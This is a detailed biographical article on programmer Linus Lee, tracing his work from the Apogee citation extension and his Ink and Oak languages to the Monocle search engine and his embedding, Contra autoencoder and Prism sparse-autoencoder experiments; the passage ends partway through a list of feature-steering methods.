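# Linus Lee (thesephist): his career from personal software projects to Notion AI and Thrive Capital

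## Early web projects, Berkeley and first jobs, 2014 to 2020

Linus Lee is a programmer and writer, known online as thesephist, who researches and advises on AI at the investment firm Thrive Capital. He grew up in Korea and Indiana. He says in his website biography that he has made well over 100 side projects, including programming languages and 3D renderers, and written about half a million words of blog posts.

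Much of his recent work concerns ways of reading and editing text with AI, and describing it requires four terms. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict and generate text. An embedding is a list of numbers a model uses to represent a text or image, so that similar items get similar lists. Latent space is the space of all the embeddings a model can produce, and directions in it can correspond to qualities such as length or tone. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal numbers represent and how they produce its output.

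Lee told the Latent Space podcast, in *Building the AI × UX Scenius*, that he had hardly worked on AI before he took 2022 off to do his own research. Until then he mostly made websites, browser extensions and tools for programmers.

### Learning to code in Indiana

Lee learned to program in high school in West Lafayette, the Indiana town beside Purdue University. In an interview with Peters (2025), *How Linus Lee reflects on life and human-computer interaction*, he recalled building small websites for school clubs and struggling for weeks with HTML and CSS, the languages that set a web page's content and appearance. His account on his *Projects* page is slightly different, saying that he learned in 2014 by building a website for himself. The same page lists a simple browser game from his second year of high school and an app that calculated grades for students in his school district.

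He began writing online in 2014, at first on the free service Blogger. The earliest entry in his list of *Posts* is from 31 July, and by the end of December he had published 40, about two a week. In one of the first, he gave tips on how to "un-school".

In his sophomore year, Lee started a student-run online publication, which he called his first "entrepreneurial" venture in *Starting a company is the most educational thing I've done* (2017). That year he also tried to collect video clips about his school from classmates, and got eight or nine, all from friends he had already recruited. In *How to find your people, or, my story* (2020), he described the video project as a public failure, after which he kept making small apps, but alone.

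### Apogee

The most successful of the early apps was Apogee, a citation maker for school papers. Lee's school used the Modern Language Association (MLA) style, which prescribes the order and punctuation of a web page's author, title, site and date. Lee (2017), in *Some small lessons from accidentally doing citations for 16,000 people*, recalled that he hated writing citations. On the bus home from a debate tournament, he wrote down a name for an app that would turn a link into an MLA citation.

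Lee built Apogee as a Chrome extension because he did not know how to make iPhone apps. Web pages usually carry metadata, such as the title, author and publication date, in labelled fields that the browser does not display. Apogee arranged these details into an MLA or APA citation, which students pasted into their papers. A tool like this depends on how well each site fills in its fields. Lee's first version worked on only a handful of sites.

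Lee dated the bus ride to April 2014, but he probably meant 2015. He called himself a sophomore at the time, and he finished high school a semester early in December 2016, so he would have been a sophomore in the spring of 2015. The growth figures, which come from that post, *Projects* and Lee's *The value of the Gap* (2016), also fit a launch in August 2015. The dates in the first four rows assume that launch date.

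| When | Users, by Lee's count |
|---|---|
| Three weeks after launch | 3 |
| A few months after launch | about 100 |
| End of the 2015–16 school year | between 4,000 and 5,000 |
| Early summer 2016 | 2,000 |
| November 2016 | almost 7,000 |
| Start of 2017 | about 13,000 |
| March 2017 | 16,000 a week |
| Peak, undated | about 125,000 a week in one place, over 130,000 in another |

The summer drop, which took a couple of weeks, is what one would expect of a homework tool. The gap between the two peak figures hardly matters, but the timing of the peak is more interesting. Lee sold Apogee in 2017. In a later note he said he sold it when he left high school, but in March 2017, three months after finishing school, he was still writing about it as his own. That October, in *5 ways that gap years will ruin your life* (2017), he mentioned having grown a software product to over 30,000 users, presumably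 Apogee. If so, its user base then quadrupled, either in the last weeks of the year while he still owned it or under its new owner, and in the second case part of the growth was not his doing. He doesn't name the buyer or the price.

Lee concluded from this that making something that works well for a real need does more to spread software than marketing. His three other extensions in the Chrome store had about 140 users between them, and he reasoned that none of them solved a problem as irritating as citations. He also admitted that he publicised those three less, which weakens the comparison. Still, he had no advertising budget and faced established competitors such as EasyBib, so the quality of the citation extension must have accounted for a good deal of its growth.

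### The gap year and Spensa

Lee decided in early 2016 to finish high school that December, a semester ahead of his class. At first he only wanted some free months before starting college in autumn 2017. He spent the summer as a web development intern at Spensa, a technology company near home. By the end of the summer he had the chance to take a full-time job, evidently at Spensa, and to continue a company with a co-founder. After about two months of asking students, alumni and colleagues for advice, he put off college for another year.

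He called the break nearly seventeen months long, apparently counting the five months of school he skipped plus the extra year. The time from December 2016 to the start of the autumn term in 2018 is about twenty months.

He gave his reasons in *The value of the Gap*, in November 2016. He argued that employers in technology, design and business sometimes value experience above a degree, and that he could get some early. Four years of college was also a large bet of time and money, and he expected to use those years better if he had already seen the work they led to. His most important reason, he said, was that his best opportunities had come from taking a chance rather than from carefully weighing costs and benefits. As proof he listed the online magazine Cafe Avant-Garde, Apogee, Spensa and his work for the campus speaker series TEDxPurdueU. All four had gone well, but the list did not include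 the video project, so it was weak evidence of how often such chances pay off.

Lee's decision to take a gap year met resistance. In *The cost of a polarizing choice* (2017), he wrote that gap years are rare because it takes effort to persuade everyone else that the student is not throwing away their future. In October 2017, ten months in, he reported a full-time software job, volunteer teaching in computer science and freelance design. He had also worked on Trubadour, a start-up for discovering and sharing poetry, and was designing and programming for a new cryptocurrency company. He conceded that most students probably have more reasons to go straight to college than to wait.

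### Berkeley and the student start-up groups

Lee entered the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 2018. He says he "left Berkeley in 2021" but does not say there whether he earned a degree.

The claim that Lee has a computer science degree from Berkeley comes from Swyx, one of the hosts of Latent Space, who introduced him on the podcast with the words "You got your BA in computer science at Berkeley". Swyx then asked for something that was not on Lee's LinkedIn profile, which suggests that the introduction was based on that profile. Lee neither confirmed nor corrected the statement, but mentioned that he had come to the Bay Area for school. Another podcast, Cognitive Revolution, republished the conversation as *Building the AI x UX Scenius with Linus Lee of Notion AI*. Its transcript mistakenly attributes Swyx's sentence to Lee, although the speaker is plainly addressing his guest.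 On his own site, Lee writes only that he "went to school in Berkeley".

It is unconfirmed whether Lee graduated from Berkeley or took any terms off. Four years from autumn 2018 would have ended in 2022. Before then, he worked at Hack Club, a coding nonprofit, during the 2019–20 academic year, and went home to Indiana when the pandemic began. In *I'm joining Ideaflow to build a universe of better tools for ideas* (2021), he announced a full-time job at a note-taking software company, starting that February. In *Welcome to New York* (2021), written at the end of March, he counted three years in the Bay Area, which must be approximate because he spent some months in Indiana. He could still have earned a degree, since students can enrol while working and can finish early, as he had done once before.

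His activities outside class are better documented. Before Berkeley he was part of The Anvil, a student start-up group at Purdue. At Berkeley he joined Cal Hacks, which runs a hackathon (an event where teams build a project in a day or two), and Dorm Room Fund, a venture fund run by students. He stayed with both until he left Berkeley. The fund then belonged to the investment firm First Round Capital. Fortune's *Student-run VC Dorm Room Fund spins out from First Round Capital* (2022) reports that it later became independent.

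Lee joined the fund's San Francisco investment team in his first semester. Members met founders, heard their pitches and voted on whether to invest. Lee later warned applicants that the work taught members little about negotiating a deal, because every start-up got the same fixed terms. He valued the other members most, and told anyone who planned to start a company within a year that they should probably spend the time on that instead.

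### Replit and Hack Club

In 2020 Lee credited side projects for his first two jobs. In 2025 he told Peters that most of his jobs had come through writing online, but for the first two the 2020 account seems more reliable because it is more specific and closer to the events. He got the second job after a spring in which he built calculators, games and to-do apps with Torus, his own toolkit for web interfaces.

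That job was a three-month engineering internship in the summer of 2019 at Replit, then written Repl.it. Its product lets people write and run programs in a web browser. The company had about a dozen staff and, according to Lee, two million users. He said he built a small piece of the product but didn't specify which. In the evenings he wrote Ink, his first major programming language.

On his last day at Repl.it, 15 August, Lee published *Thank you Repl.it, Hello Hack Club* (2019), in which he announced his next job and explained why he thought both employers mattered. Hack Club helps teenagers around the world start coding clubs. Lee was to work on Hack Club Bank, which Changelog, a podcast publisher, describes as a fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that handles money for a project that has no legal organisation of its own, so students can accept donations and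 pay bills.

The theory starts from composition, the practice of building software out of small parts that each do one job well. The author of a part that sorts a list does not need to know what program will use it. Lee extended this idea to everything people make. Nobody can build a complex thing from scratch, so what people can build depends on the parts, or "primitives", available to them. A small team that supplies good primitives therefore has more influence than it could get from any finished product, because other people will combine them into things the team could never have thought of. Lee borrowed a distinction between bits and atoms from Hack Club's founder, Zach Latta. Replit supplied primitives for software (bits), and Hack Club Bank supplied primitives for organising money and people in the physical world (atoms).

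Apogee's success had come from knowing exactly who had the problem and answering their requests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a toolmaker need not understand the user's problem at all. Lee's partial answer was that a tool must still solve its own problem well. That is reasonable, but the hard part is still telling in advance which general tools anyone will want.

The post also offers little evidence. Replit's two million users show that people found it useful, mostly for learning and experimenting, but not that they made things its staff could not have imagined. Lee could have supported his argument better with lyrics.rip, a generator of fake pop lyrics that he and a friend built on Replit and launched that summer. It is a small example, but it fits the argument, and he later counted 800,000 hits for it. He was also praising one employer on the day he left it and another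 as he joined, so he may have been overly enthusiastic.

He stayed at Hack Club for about seven months. His *Projects* page lists Goblin, a bot from that job that posted statistics and updates from Hack Club Bank in the community's chat. In *Moving forward* (2020), dated 24 March, his last day, he wrote that his belief in the mission had only grown, but that he had not been able to do his most creative and productive work there. He planned an online radio show, a coworking space for students at Purdue and a book about communities of student makers, but meant to spend the next few weeks reading, writing and working on his larger personal projects.

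## Programming languages and a personal search engine, 2018 to 2021

After leaving Hack Club in March 2020, Lee spent a couple of months working full-time on his own software. He had already written his own programming language and web interface library, and he used them to build apps he needed every day, for notes, tasks, contacts and file syncing. He told the podcast Metamuse in *Self-made tools with Linus Lee* (2021) that he started out needing a notes app, then decided he needed an interface library to build it with, and then a language.

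Torus is a small library that needs no other libraries, and Lee uses it for most of his web apps. A Torus program keeps its data in a model, and when the data changes, Torus redraws the parts of the page that show it.

The table shows how the main pieces are related. Its dates come from Lee's posts and interviews and from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code.

| Project | Date | Purpose | Depends on |
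|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | in use by spring 2019 | web interfaces | JavaScript |
| Ink | summer 2019 | programming language | Go |
| September | about August 2020 | turns Ink into JavaScript | Ink |
| Polyx | by September 2020 | notes, tasks, contacts, files | Ink, Torus |
| Lucerne | December 2020 | Twitter reader | Ink, Torus |
| Maverick | May 2021 | runs Ink in a web page | Ink, September, Torus |
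| Monocle | July 2021 | personal search engine | Ink, Torus |
| Oak | under way by August 2021 | successor to Ink | Go |

### Ink

The idea for Ink came from an introductory computer science course at Berkeley. At the end of the semester, students built a simple interpreter for Lisp, an old language with very little syntax. The course supplied about 80% of the code. Lee told Changelog Interviews, in *Building software for yourself* (2021), that the project made him want to build a language from the ground up.

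Ink is dynamically typed, so the programmer doesn't declare whether a variable holds a number or text, and the interpreter determines this as the program runs. It is also functional, meaning that programs consist mainly of functions that take and return values. It looks a lot like JavaScript, the language of web pages, but is much smaller. In his guide, *Ink programming language*, Lee counts 10 syntactic forms, compared with more than 100 in a typical modern dynamic language.

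Ink has no "if", "for" or "while". A function repeats a step by calling itself, and a program chooses between cases by comparing a value with a list of patterns. To check whether a number is divisible by 3, by 5 or by both, for example, an Ink program puts the remainders from dividing it by 3 and by 5 in a list. 15 gives [0, 0], and 9 gives [0, 4], which fits the pattern [0, _] because the underscore matches anything.

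Lee has given two explanations for Ink's smallness. In the guide, he presents it as a principle and says he leaves a feature out whenever a programmer can get the same result with what is already there. On The Changelog, he said it wasn't ideological, and that Ink lacks inheritance (a way of defining one kind of object as a variation on another) because he didn't know how to implement it. Both can be true, since he probably started with what he could build and later came to like the result.

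The main Ink interpreter is a few thousand lines of Go. Suppose a program sets `a` to 2 and `b` to 3 and then has the line `log(a + b)`, where `log` is a function that prints its input. The interpreter handles that line in three steps:

1. The lexer groups the characters into tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces of a program. Here they are `log`, `(`, `a`, `+`, `b` and `)`.
2. The parser arranges the tokens into a syntax tree, which records what belongs to what. At the top is a call to `log`. Below it is an addition, and below that are the variables `a` and `b`.
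3. The evaluator works through the tree and carries it out. It looks up the two variables, adds 2 and 3, and passes the result to `log`, which prints 5.

Lee also wrote Schrift, an experimental version in Rust that translates the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and runs that instead. He estimated that well-written Ink programs take two to four times as long to run as the same programs in Python, which is itself not a fast language. When the hosts of The Changelog asked what would happen if someone built a start-up on Ink, he called that a nightmare and said JavaScript was clearly the better language.

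### September and Oak

Browsers can run JavaScript but not Ink, so Lee wrote *September* (2020), a compiler that translates Ink into JavaScript. According to his documentation, its first two steps are the same as the interpreter's. September then analyses the tree and adds what JavaScript needs but Ink leaves out. For instance, it marks the first use of each variable, because JavaScript requires a declaration there. Finally, it writes out a JavaScript program instead of carrying out the instructions itself.

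Some operations don't translate directly. In Ink, the symbol `~` turns 5 into -5 and true into false, while JavaScript has a separate symbol for each. September replaces `~` with a call to a small JavaScript function that checks which kind of value it receives. Lee could have compiled to WebAssembly, a lower-level format that browsers also run. In an August 2020 tweet, which he included in his blog post about the compiler, he said JavaScript was less work because it was closer to Ink and because WebAssembly lacked built-in garbage collection, the automatic freeing of memory.

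September is written in Ink, so at first it could run only on an Ink interpreter. But Lee could use September to translate its own source code into JavaScript, producing a copy that runs without an Ink interpreter. Programmers call such a compiler self-hosting. In a web page, this copy can translate a new Ink program into JavaScript, which the browser can run immediately.

The 2020 documentation lists self-hosting as a goal, and several functions for reading files and using the network were still blank. Lee had self-hosting working by the end of May 2021, when he built Maverick, a web page for writing and running Ink. Translating its own code is a good test of a compiler because the code is long and fairly intricate, but it tests only the parts of Ink that September uses.

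Lee started working on Oak in 2021 because GopherCon, a conference for Go programmers, had invited him to speak about writing a language in Go. He thought the Ink interpreter's code was too ugly to show. Since he would have to rewrite much of it anyway, he decided to fix the language as well.

Most of the changes dealt with annoyances Lee had run into while building apps. Ink used symbols almost everywhere, which he liked but found hard to work with, so Oak has more English keywords. Ink's file functions could not keep a file open or add to the end of one, and Oak's are more practical. Oak also has a pipe operator, `|>`, which passes the result of one function to the next, so a chain of steps reads from left to right. September was a separate download, but Lee wrote in *Updates on 2021/10/11* that he had built Oak's JavaScript compiler into the language itself, so everyone with Oak would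 have the compiler and Oak's standard tests would cover it.

### Monocle

Monocle, a personal search engine, got the most attention of these projects. Lee first raised the idea in a tweet on 13 July 2020, asking what a search engine for his own data should include. He built a prototype almost a year later, over the weekend of 3 July 2021, and described it days later in *Building Monocle, a universal personal search engine for life* (2021). He said on The Changelog that the work took a week or two, presumably counting what he added after the weekend.

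*Monocle* covers tens of thousands of documents, including blog posts, journal entries, notes, contacts, tweets and the full text of web pages Lee had bookmarked. According to Lee's documentation, each source has its own small module that converts its contents into a standard form. Every document gets an identifier, its text, a count of each word in it and, where possible, a title and a link. Much of the data comes from Noct, Lee's own file storage system, so he knew where to find it and what format it was in.

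A second program then builds an inverted index, which lists every word along with the documents that contain it, like the index at the back of a book. Lee rebuilt the index at most a few times a week, which was enough for his purposes.

When he types a query, Monocle splits it into words and drops very common ones such as "for". It then adds variations of each remaining word, so that "tools" also finds "tool" and "tooling". The method is crude and produces non-words such as "toolment", but these do no harm because no document contains them. A document must match at least one variation of every word in the query. Monocle sorts the matches by tf-idf, a standard measure that favours words that are frequent in a document and rare in the collection. Lee doesn't give his exact formula, but a common one scores each word as

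tf × ln(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. A document's score is the sum over the words in the query.

The following example is an illustration with invented documents:

- Document 1, a blog post: "Garden notes for spring"
- Document 2, a journal entry: "Notes on the garden: a garden needs water"
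- Document 3, a tweet: "Notes on baking bread"

| Word | Documents containing it |
|---|---|
| garden | 1 (once), 2 (twice) |
| notes | 1, 2, 3 (once each) |
| spring | 1 |
| needs, water | 2 |
| baking, bread | 3 |

Suppose the query is "note on gardens". Monocle would drop "on" and expand "note" to include "notes" and "gardens" to include "garden". Document 3 has "notes" but nothing about gardens, so Monocle would exclude it. "Notes" appears in all three documents, so it scores ln(3/3), or 0, and doesn't affect the ranking. "Garden" appears in two of the three, so it scores ln(3/2), or about 0.41, for each occurrence. Document 1 gets 0.41 and document 2, the journal entry, gets 0.81, so document 2 ranks first.

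Lee wanted results to change with every keystroke, even on a slow connection, so Monocle downloads the whole compressed index when it opens and searches it in the browser. The compressed index is a few megabytes; the 50-megabyte file Lee mentioned on The Changelog was probably the uncompressed data. Downloading the whole index is sensible for one person, but it would be a poor design for a shared service, where each user should see only some of the documents. For the public demo, Lee built a separate index without his private material.

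Monocle soon became the default search engine in Lee's browser. In *The web browser as a tool of thought* (2021), he said he often used it to look up people without having to remember which app he had put them in. Once he searched for "trigram index", a database technique he thought was new to him, and found he had already read an article that mentioned it. In a later note he said Monocle had almost completely solved the problem of being unable to find things he had seen before. The only evidence for this is Lee's own account, though he is best placed to judge whether the tool suits him.

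The main weakness is that keyword search misses documents that make the same point in different words. Lee soon tried to address this with Revery, which used embeddings to search by meaning.

### The case for software made for one person

Lee gave his most general argument in an undated note on "non-industrial software" in *Linus's stream*, his micro-blog. He wrote that people tend to assume all software is a product, and that products come with heavy constraints. They have to be built by teams with differing goals and skills, attract thousands or millions of users to make money, include billing and analytics, and be easy for newcomers to learn. A developer writing software for one person can ignore these constraints. Lee's own apps, for example, contain no login code because a single login protects his whole server.

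Lee compared good technology to the things in a kitchen, which are familiar, durable and suited to the way their owner works. In his analogy, most people don't need professional equipment, and someone who can program can build their own tools and use them to make software for themselves and their friends.

Lee once believed that his own tools would save him at least as much time as he spent making them. By October 2021 he had largely given up this belief, and said on the Metamuse podcast that the argument "may be a little flawed". In a note from around the same time, he wrote that he trusted his tools more and had a closer relationship with them, even if he got no more done per hour.

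Lee had a few dozen projects online at once. To keep them easy to maintain, he told Metamuse, he makes each one small enough to finish and simple enough to rewrite. He keeps data in plain files that any replacement can read, and avoids outside packages because they go out of date. He had rewritten his notes app a couple of times over several years, and said it didn't take long.

That works for separate apps, but less well for the parts they share. Lee told The Changelog that he couldn't correct Ink's early design mistakes without breaking the programs he had written in it. He fixed the mistakes in Oak, but then had two languages to maintain. He had also written a code formatter for Ink, and a viewer for GitHub because the code-sharing site colours code only in reasonably popular languages. He plainly enjoyed this work, though someone who just wanted a notes app would not.

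Lee said that having no users left him free to change or shut down anything he liked, and that anyone who disagreed with his choices could fork the code, meaning copy it and develop their own version. Few people did so. At one count by Ecosyste.ms, Monocle had 1,446 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, but only 36 forks. Ink had 549 stars and 11 forks.

Lee cared most, however, about getting people to build something of their own, which forks don't measure. The Changelog's hosts had found Apollo, a personal search engine whose maker listed Monocle as an inspiration. The developer Andrew Healey discovered Ink through Polyx, as he recounts in *Learning the Ink Programming Language*. He later rewrote part of Ink in Rust and made his own language, Golfcart, which he describes in *Creating the Golfcart Programming Language*. These examples are good but few, and both makers could already program.

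The kitchen comparison is also weakest here, because most adults can cook something but can't write an app. Lee replied on The Changelog that people should start by assuming they can probably build a thing and see how far they get. Many people had told him they'd wanted a personal search engine for years, and he pointed out that they could have written one in Python without inventing a language first. That is a fair point about programmers, but it doesn't help anyone else. In his post on Monocle, Lee conceded that very few people even have their data organized well enough for such a tool.

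On Metamuse he suggested a partial solution, based on Replit. People could pick an app from a store and click once to get a private copy with its own data and small server, without needing to program. But someone else would have designed the software, so they would lose much of the fit and understanding that Lee valued in his own.

### Ideaflow

Through his day job, Lee could also reach people who couldn't build their own tools. He worked briefly at Ideaflow in the summer of 2020 on a prototype that laid a user's notes over the web pages they were reading. For example, someone reading about ray tracing, a way of rendering 3D images, would see their old notes on path tracing, a related method. He returned full-time in February 2021 to work on the company's note-taking app, which was then in closed testing.

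His announcement described two urges in anyone who keeps notes: the "Collector" urge to save every idea and the "Librarian" urge to keep them in order. Ideaflow aimed to satisfy both. In *Habitcrafting and tool-making* (2021), Lee argued that such an app succeeds only if using it becomes a habit, so it has to be fast, consistent and always within reach. He had held his own tools to much the same standard. He told The Changelog that he used his side projects to try out ideas about search and grouping related notes, and then took some of them to work.

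By August 2021 Lee was losing interest in note-taking apps because of his side projects. After a week of using Monocle, he had concluded that no single app could be a "second brain", because what a person knows is scattered across email, messages, tweets and elsewhere. He also complained that most so-called tools for thought only helped people remember, and left them to make every connection themselves. He wanted software that understood language well enough to make some of those connections for them. He was still at Ideaflow when Metamuse released its interview with him on 28 October, and he spent 2022 on independent research, so he probably left Ideaflow around the end of 2021.

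## Independent research and experiments in latent space, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Lee worked on better ways for people to use language models. He told the online publication Every, in *Linus Lee Is Living With AI* (2022), that he spent the first half of the year on older language-processing methods and turned to language models in May or June.

CoStructure, a reading tool Lee showed to Every, used the older methods. It ranked each sentence in an article by how many other sentences resembled it, then highlighted the top ones in yellow. Readers could skim the highlights and click one to find related sentences. Lee preferred this to a written summary because readers still have to read through a summary and return to the article for any detail.

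Around June, he wrote on his micro-blog, *Linus's stream*, that a residency at an applied AI lab might be a good way to structure his work. He soon began one at Betaworks, a New York start-up studio and investor. In a notice for an event that autumn, Betaworks (2022) called him its "very first Researcher in Residence" and said he had spent the previous few months on what might come after today's written text. His *Research* page lists "Sentence Gradients", a talk at Betaworks, as his first public demonstration of controlling text from a model's latent space.

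By the middle of 2022, Lee could group and blend embeddings, but he couldn't tell what any number in them meant. Without that, he later wrote, embedding spaces were "glorified ranking algorithms". In January 2023 he wrote that he was happiest working on ideas at an early stage, but wanted to learn how they reach billions of people. He went to Notion to learn this, and carried out the later experiments while working there.

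### The argument against prompts

Lee published two essays in the first week of May 2022. In the first, he argued that new computing abilities usually reach people in their rawest form. Early desktop computers made everyone deal with files and folders because the machine stored data that way, whereas a phone shows photos and songs and hides the files. A language model's raw ability is to continue a piece of text, so the first products were text boxes and chatbots. He thought these were unlikely to be the best interfaces.

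Lee wrote that chat is a poor way to keep track of information. Someone booking a return flight on a travel site can still see the outbound flight on the screen, but in a conversation they have to remember it or ask again. Chat works well for checking the weather or sending a message. For longer tasks, he suggested that the person and the model edit a shared document.

The second essay, *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), is about prompts, the written instructions people give a model. Prompts take time to write, hold little information, and can't easily be adjusted in small steps, such as to make the output slightly more specific. Lee wanted to drag a handle on an essay to make it less formal, or drag one sentence onto another and see what lay between them.

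He considered this a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, and called interfaces "worryingly stagnant" compared with what models could do. He gave the example of Gopher, a Google language model whose developers started conversations with a prompt of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), much of which told the model to be truthful, respectful and inclusive. Lee argued that if people can only express their values in such a coarse way, they will find it harder to keep more complex models in line with those values. He concluded that interface design is part of alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human intentions and values.

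Lee is right that words are bad at small adjustments. But words let people ask for changes that no designer thought of, while a slider can only adjust a quality that someone has already identified. The safety argument is weaker, because Gopher's prompt shows only that its developers relied on written instructions, not that another interface would have worked better.

He also admitted he didn't know what should replace the prompt. He wanted something like a computer file for ideas, which people could move, inspect and trace to its origin. At the time he doubted that interpretability would help much, and wrote that even a fully understood model probably wouldn't give people the feeling of guiding text by hand. Two years later, he used interpretability research to try to create that feeling.

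### Revery

Lee's first experiment with embeddings, Revery, predates his year off. He created its code repository on 1 August 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms. Revery searches the same documents as Monocle, his keyword search engine, but looks for similar meaning instead of matching words.

Lee's documentation for *Revery* explains the method. He started with a public set of embeddings for 50,000 words, each a list of 300 numbers. Revery averages the embeddings of the words in a document to get one embedding for the whole document. It does the same for the web page Lee is reading, then ranks about 25,000 documents by their cosine similarity to that page:

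cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The formula gives 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that embeddings have only two dimensions and an article on gardening has the embedding (3, 4). One of Lee's notes contains the words "soil", at (4, 2), and "seeds", at (4, 4), so the note's embedding is their average, (4, 3). Another note contains only "invoice", so its embedding is the same as that word's, (5, 0). The embeddings of the article and the two notes all have length 5.

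- Soil and seeds: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Invoice: (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.6

Revery would rank the note about soil and seeds first, even if the article used neither word.

Lee mostly used Revery through a browser extension. While he was reading about South Korea's culture and economy, a keystroke brought up pieces he had saved on Korean pop culture and the country's falling population. He found Revery better than Monocle for exploring a topic but worse for finding something he remembered. Averaging word embeddings ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same embedding. This matters little for finding documents on the same subject, but it would be a serious problem for editing sentences.

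### Turning embeddings back into text

To edit a sentence through its embedding, Lee needed a model that could turn the embedding back into words. He built a text autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses a passage into one embedding and a decoder trained to reconstruct the passage from it. Montero, Pappas and Smith had already built one from an existing language model (*Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models*, 2021).

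Lee called his models Contra and described them in a model card, *Bottleneck T5*. He started from T5, a Google language model with an encoder and a decoder, and changed it so that the decoder received all its information about a passage through a single embedding. He trained the models on part of the English Wikipedia, hiding 30% of the tokens in each passage and having the models reproduce the full text.

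Contra handles up to 512 tokens, but not always accurately. In the card's examples, it reproduces a sentence about a quick brown fox word for word. But when Lee gave it a sentence introducing himself, it changed "My name is Linus" to "I'm named after Linus". According to Lee, it works best on encyclopedic prose and less well on technical or conversational text.

He demonstrated what one could do with such a model in a conference talk, *The Hidden Life of Embeddings* (2023). Prompting, he said there, was like "steering a car from the backseat with a pool noodle". His alternative was to find a direction in latent space that corresponds to a quality such as length. He did this by comparing the average embeddings of groups of examples. The usual form of the calculation is

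direction = average of short examples − average of long examples

new embedding = old embedding + strength × direction

Contra then scales the result to length 1, and the decoder turns it into text. Lee's test passage described *Diaspora*, a science fiction novel by Greg Egan. As he moved its embedding along the "shorter" direction, the decoded passages got shorter but stayed on the same topic. He could put several versions on a canvas, copy the one he liked and make the copy more negative. He could also compare texts by measuring how far each one lay along a direction. A pessimistic rewrite of the passage scored much higher than the original on negative sentiment and about the same on length.

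Lee then combined the embeddings of two passages crudely, by joining the first half of one to the second half of the other. The decoder produced readable text that mixed the subjects and styles of both passages. The mixing is more interesting than the readability, because a decoder trained on Wikipedia tends to write fluent sentences whatever it is given.

In the talk, Lee also described training a linear adapter, a single layer of weighted sums, to convert embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 into ones his decoder could read. Given only the converted embedding of a passage, the decoder recovered the title *Diaspora*, the quotation marks, the general subject and, on some runs, roughly the author's name. Because the adapter is so simple, its success suggests that the two models arrange meaning in similar ways. But an encyclopedic passage about a published novel was an easy case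 for a decoder trained on Wikipedia, and Lee didn't measure how often the method worked.

Morris and colleagues (2023) did measure this, using a different method. According to *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, they recovered 60% of 32-token passages exactly from the same OpenAI embeddings, but only 8% of passages of up to 128 tokens. Their program guesses a passage, computes the guess's embedding and corrects the guess, up to 50 times. Storing embeddings of private documents could therefore expose much of their content to others.

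Lee also made a version for images. It gradually turned a photograph of him into a cartoon and made him look sad, but it failed to add a beach.

### Prism

All these directions came from examples Lee had chosen, so he could find only the qualities he thought to look for. At the end of the 2023 talk he mentioned new research that found directions automatically, by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and others. Anthropic had reported in October 2023 that the method worked on a very small language model. Lee began applying it to his embeddings in December, finished most of the work by February 2024 and published Prism on 22 June.

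Prism uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few active features. Each feature is a direction the network finds, often matching a recognisable topic or style. The method assumes that a model represents far more features than its embeddings have numbers, so their directions must overlap. It also assumes that any one sentence involves only a few features, so it should be possible to work out which ones are present.

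The sparse autoencoder takes an embedding x and computes f, a list with one activation for each feature:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

W₁ is a table of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches those features off. The network then rebuilds the embedding from the features that are still on:

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible:

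loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term measures how far the rebuilt embedding is from the original. The second adds up the activations and multiplies the total by λ, which sets how strongly training favours using few features.

For example, three features in a two-dimensional space might have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with offsets of zero. The embedding (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also twice the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the activations add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so the loss is lower with the single feature.

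Lee split a public collection of English text into about 31 million sentences, embedded them with Contra and trained on them twice. He tried dictionaries (the full sets of features) 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the size of the embedding, but only the smallest gave good results. The last column of the table shows the embedding size multiplied by eight.

| Contra model | Parameters | Numbers in an embedding | Features in Prism |
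|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 million | 512 | 4,096 |
| Base | 220 million | 768 | 6,144 |
| Large | 770 million | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| XL | 3 billion | 2,048 | 16,384 |

The number of useful features is lower, because some almost never activate and have no clear meaning. Lee found that larger models had more specific features. For example, the small model had a general feature for Christian themes, while the XL model had one for apocalyptic themes and another for interpreting Bible verses. He attributed this to model size, but the larger models also had larger dictionaries, which could explain some of the difference.

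### Labelling and editing

Lee used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to label the features. For each feature, he gave GPT-4 up to 50 of the sentences that activated it most, along with some that did not activate it, and asked what the first group had in common. GPT-4 then estimated the share of each group that fitted the label, and Lee subtracted the second group's share from the first's to score the label. For example, a label that fits 95% of the activating sentences and 5% of the others scores 0.9. A vague label such as "coherent English sentences" scores 0 because it fits every sentence in both groups.

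Lee found that the scores matched his own judgement, but he didn't study the whole set systematically. The sentences that activate a feature most may also be misleading. If a feature responded strongly to legal terms and more weakly to something unrelated, its label would cover only the legal terms.

In *Seeing Like a Language Model* (2024), a talk he gave before publishing Prism, Lee demonstrated the labels on a paragraph about Taylor Swift. The active features included ones for lists, dates and female pronouns. He then turned on a legal feature, and the decoder produced a similar paragraph about something between music and law. This is an example of steering, or changing a model's output by editing its internal numbers instead of its instructions.

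Lee tried three ways of making such an edit:

1. **Addition** adds the feature's direction to the embedding. It makes strong changes, but often disturbs other parts of the text.
2. **Intervention** converts the embedding into features, changes one activation and converts it back. It then adds whatever the sparse autoencoder had failed to reproduce in the original.
3. **Feature gradients** start with addition, then adjust the embedding in many small steps until its features are as close as possible to the desired ones.

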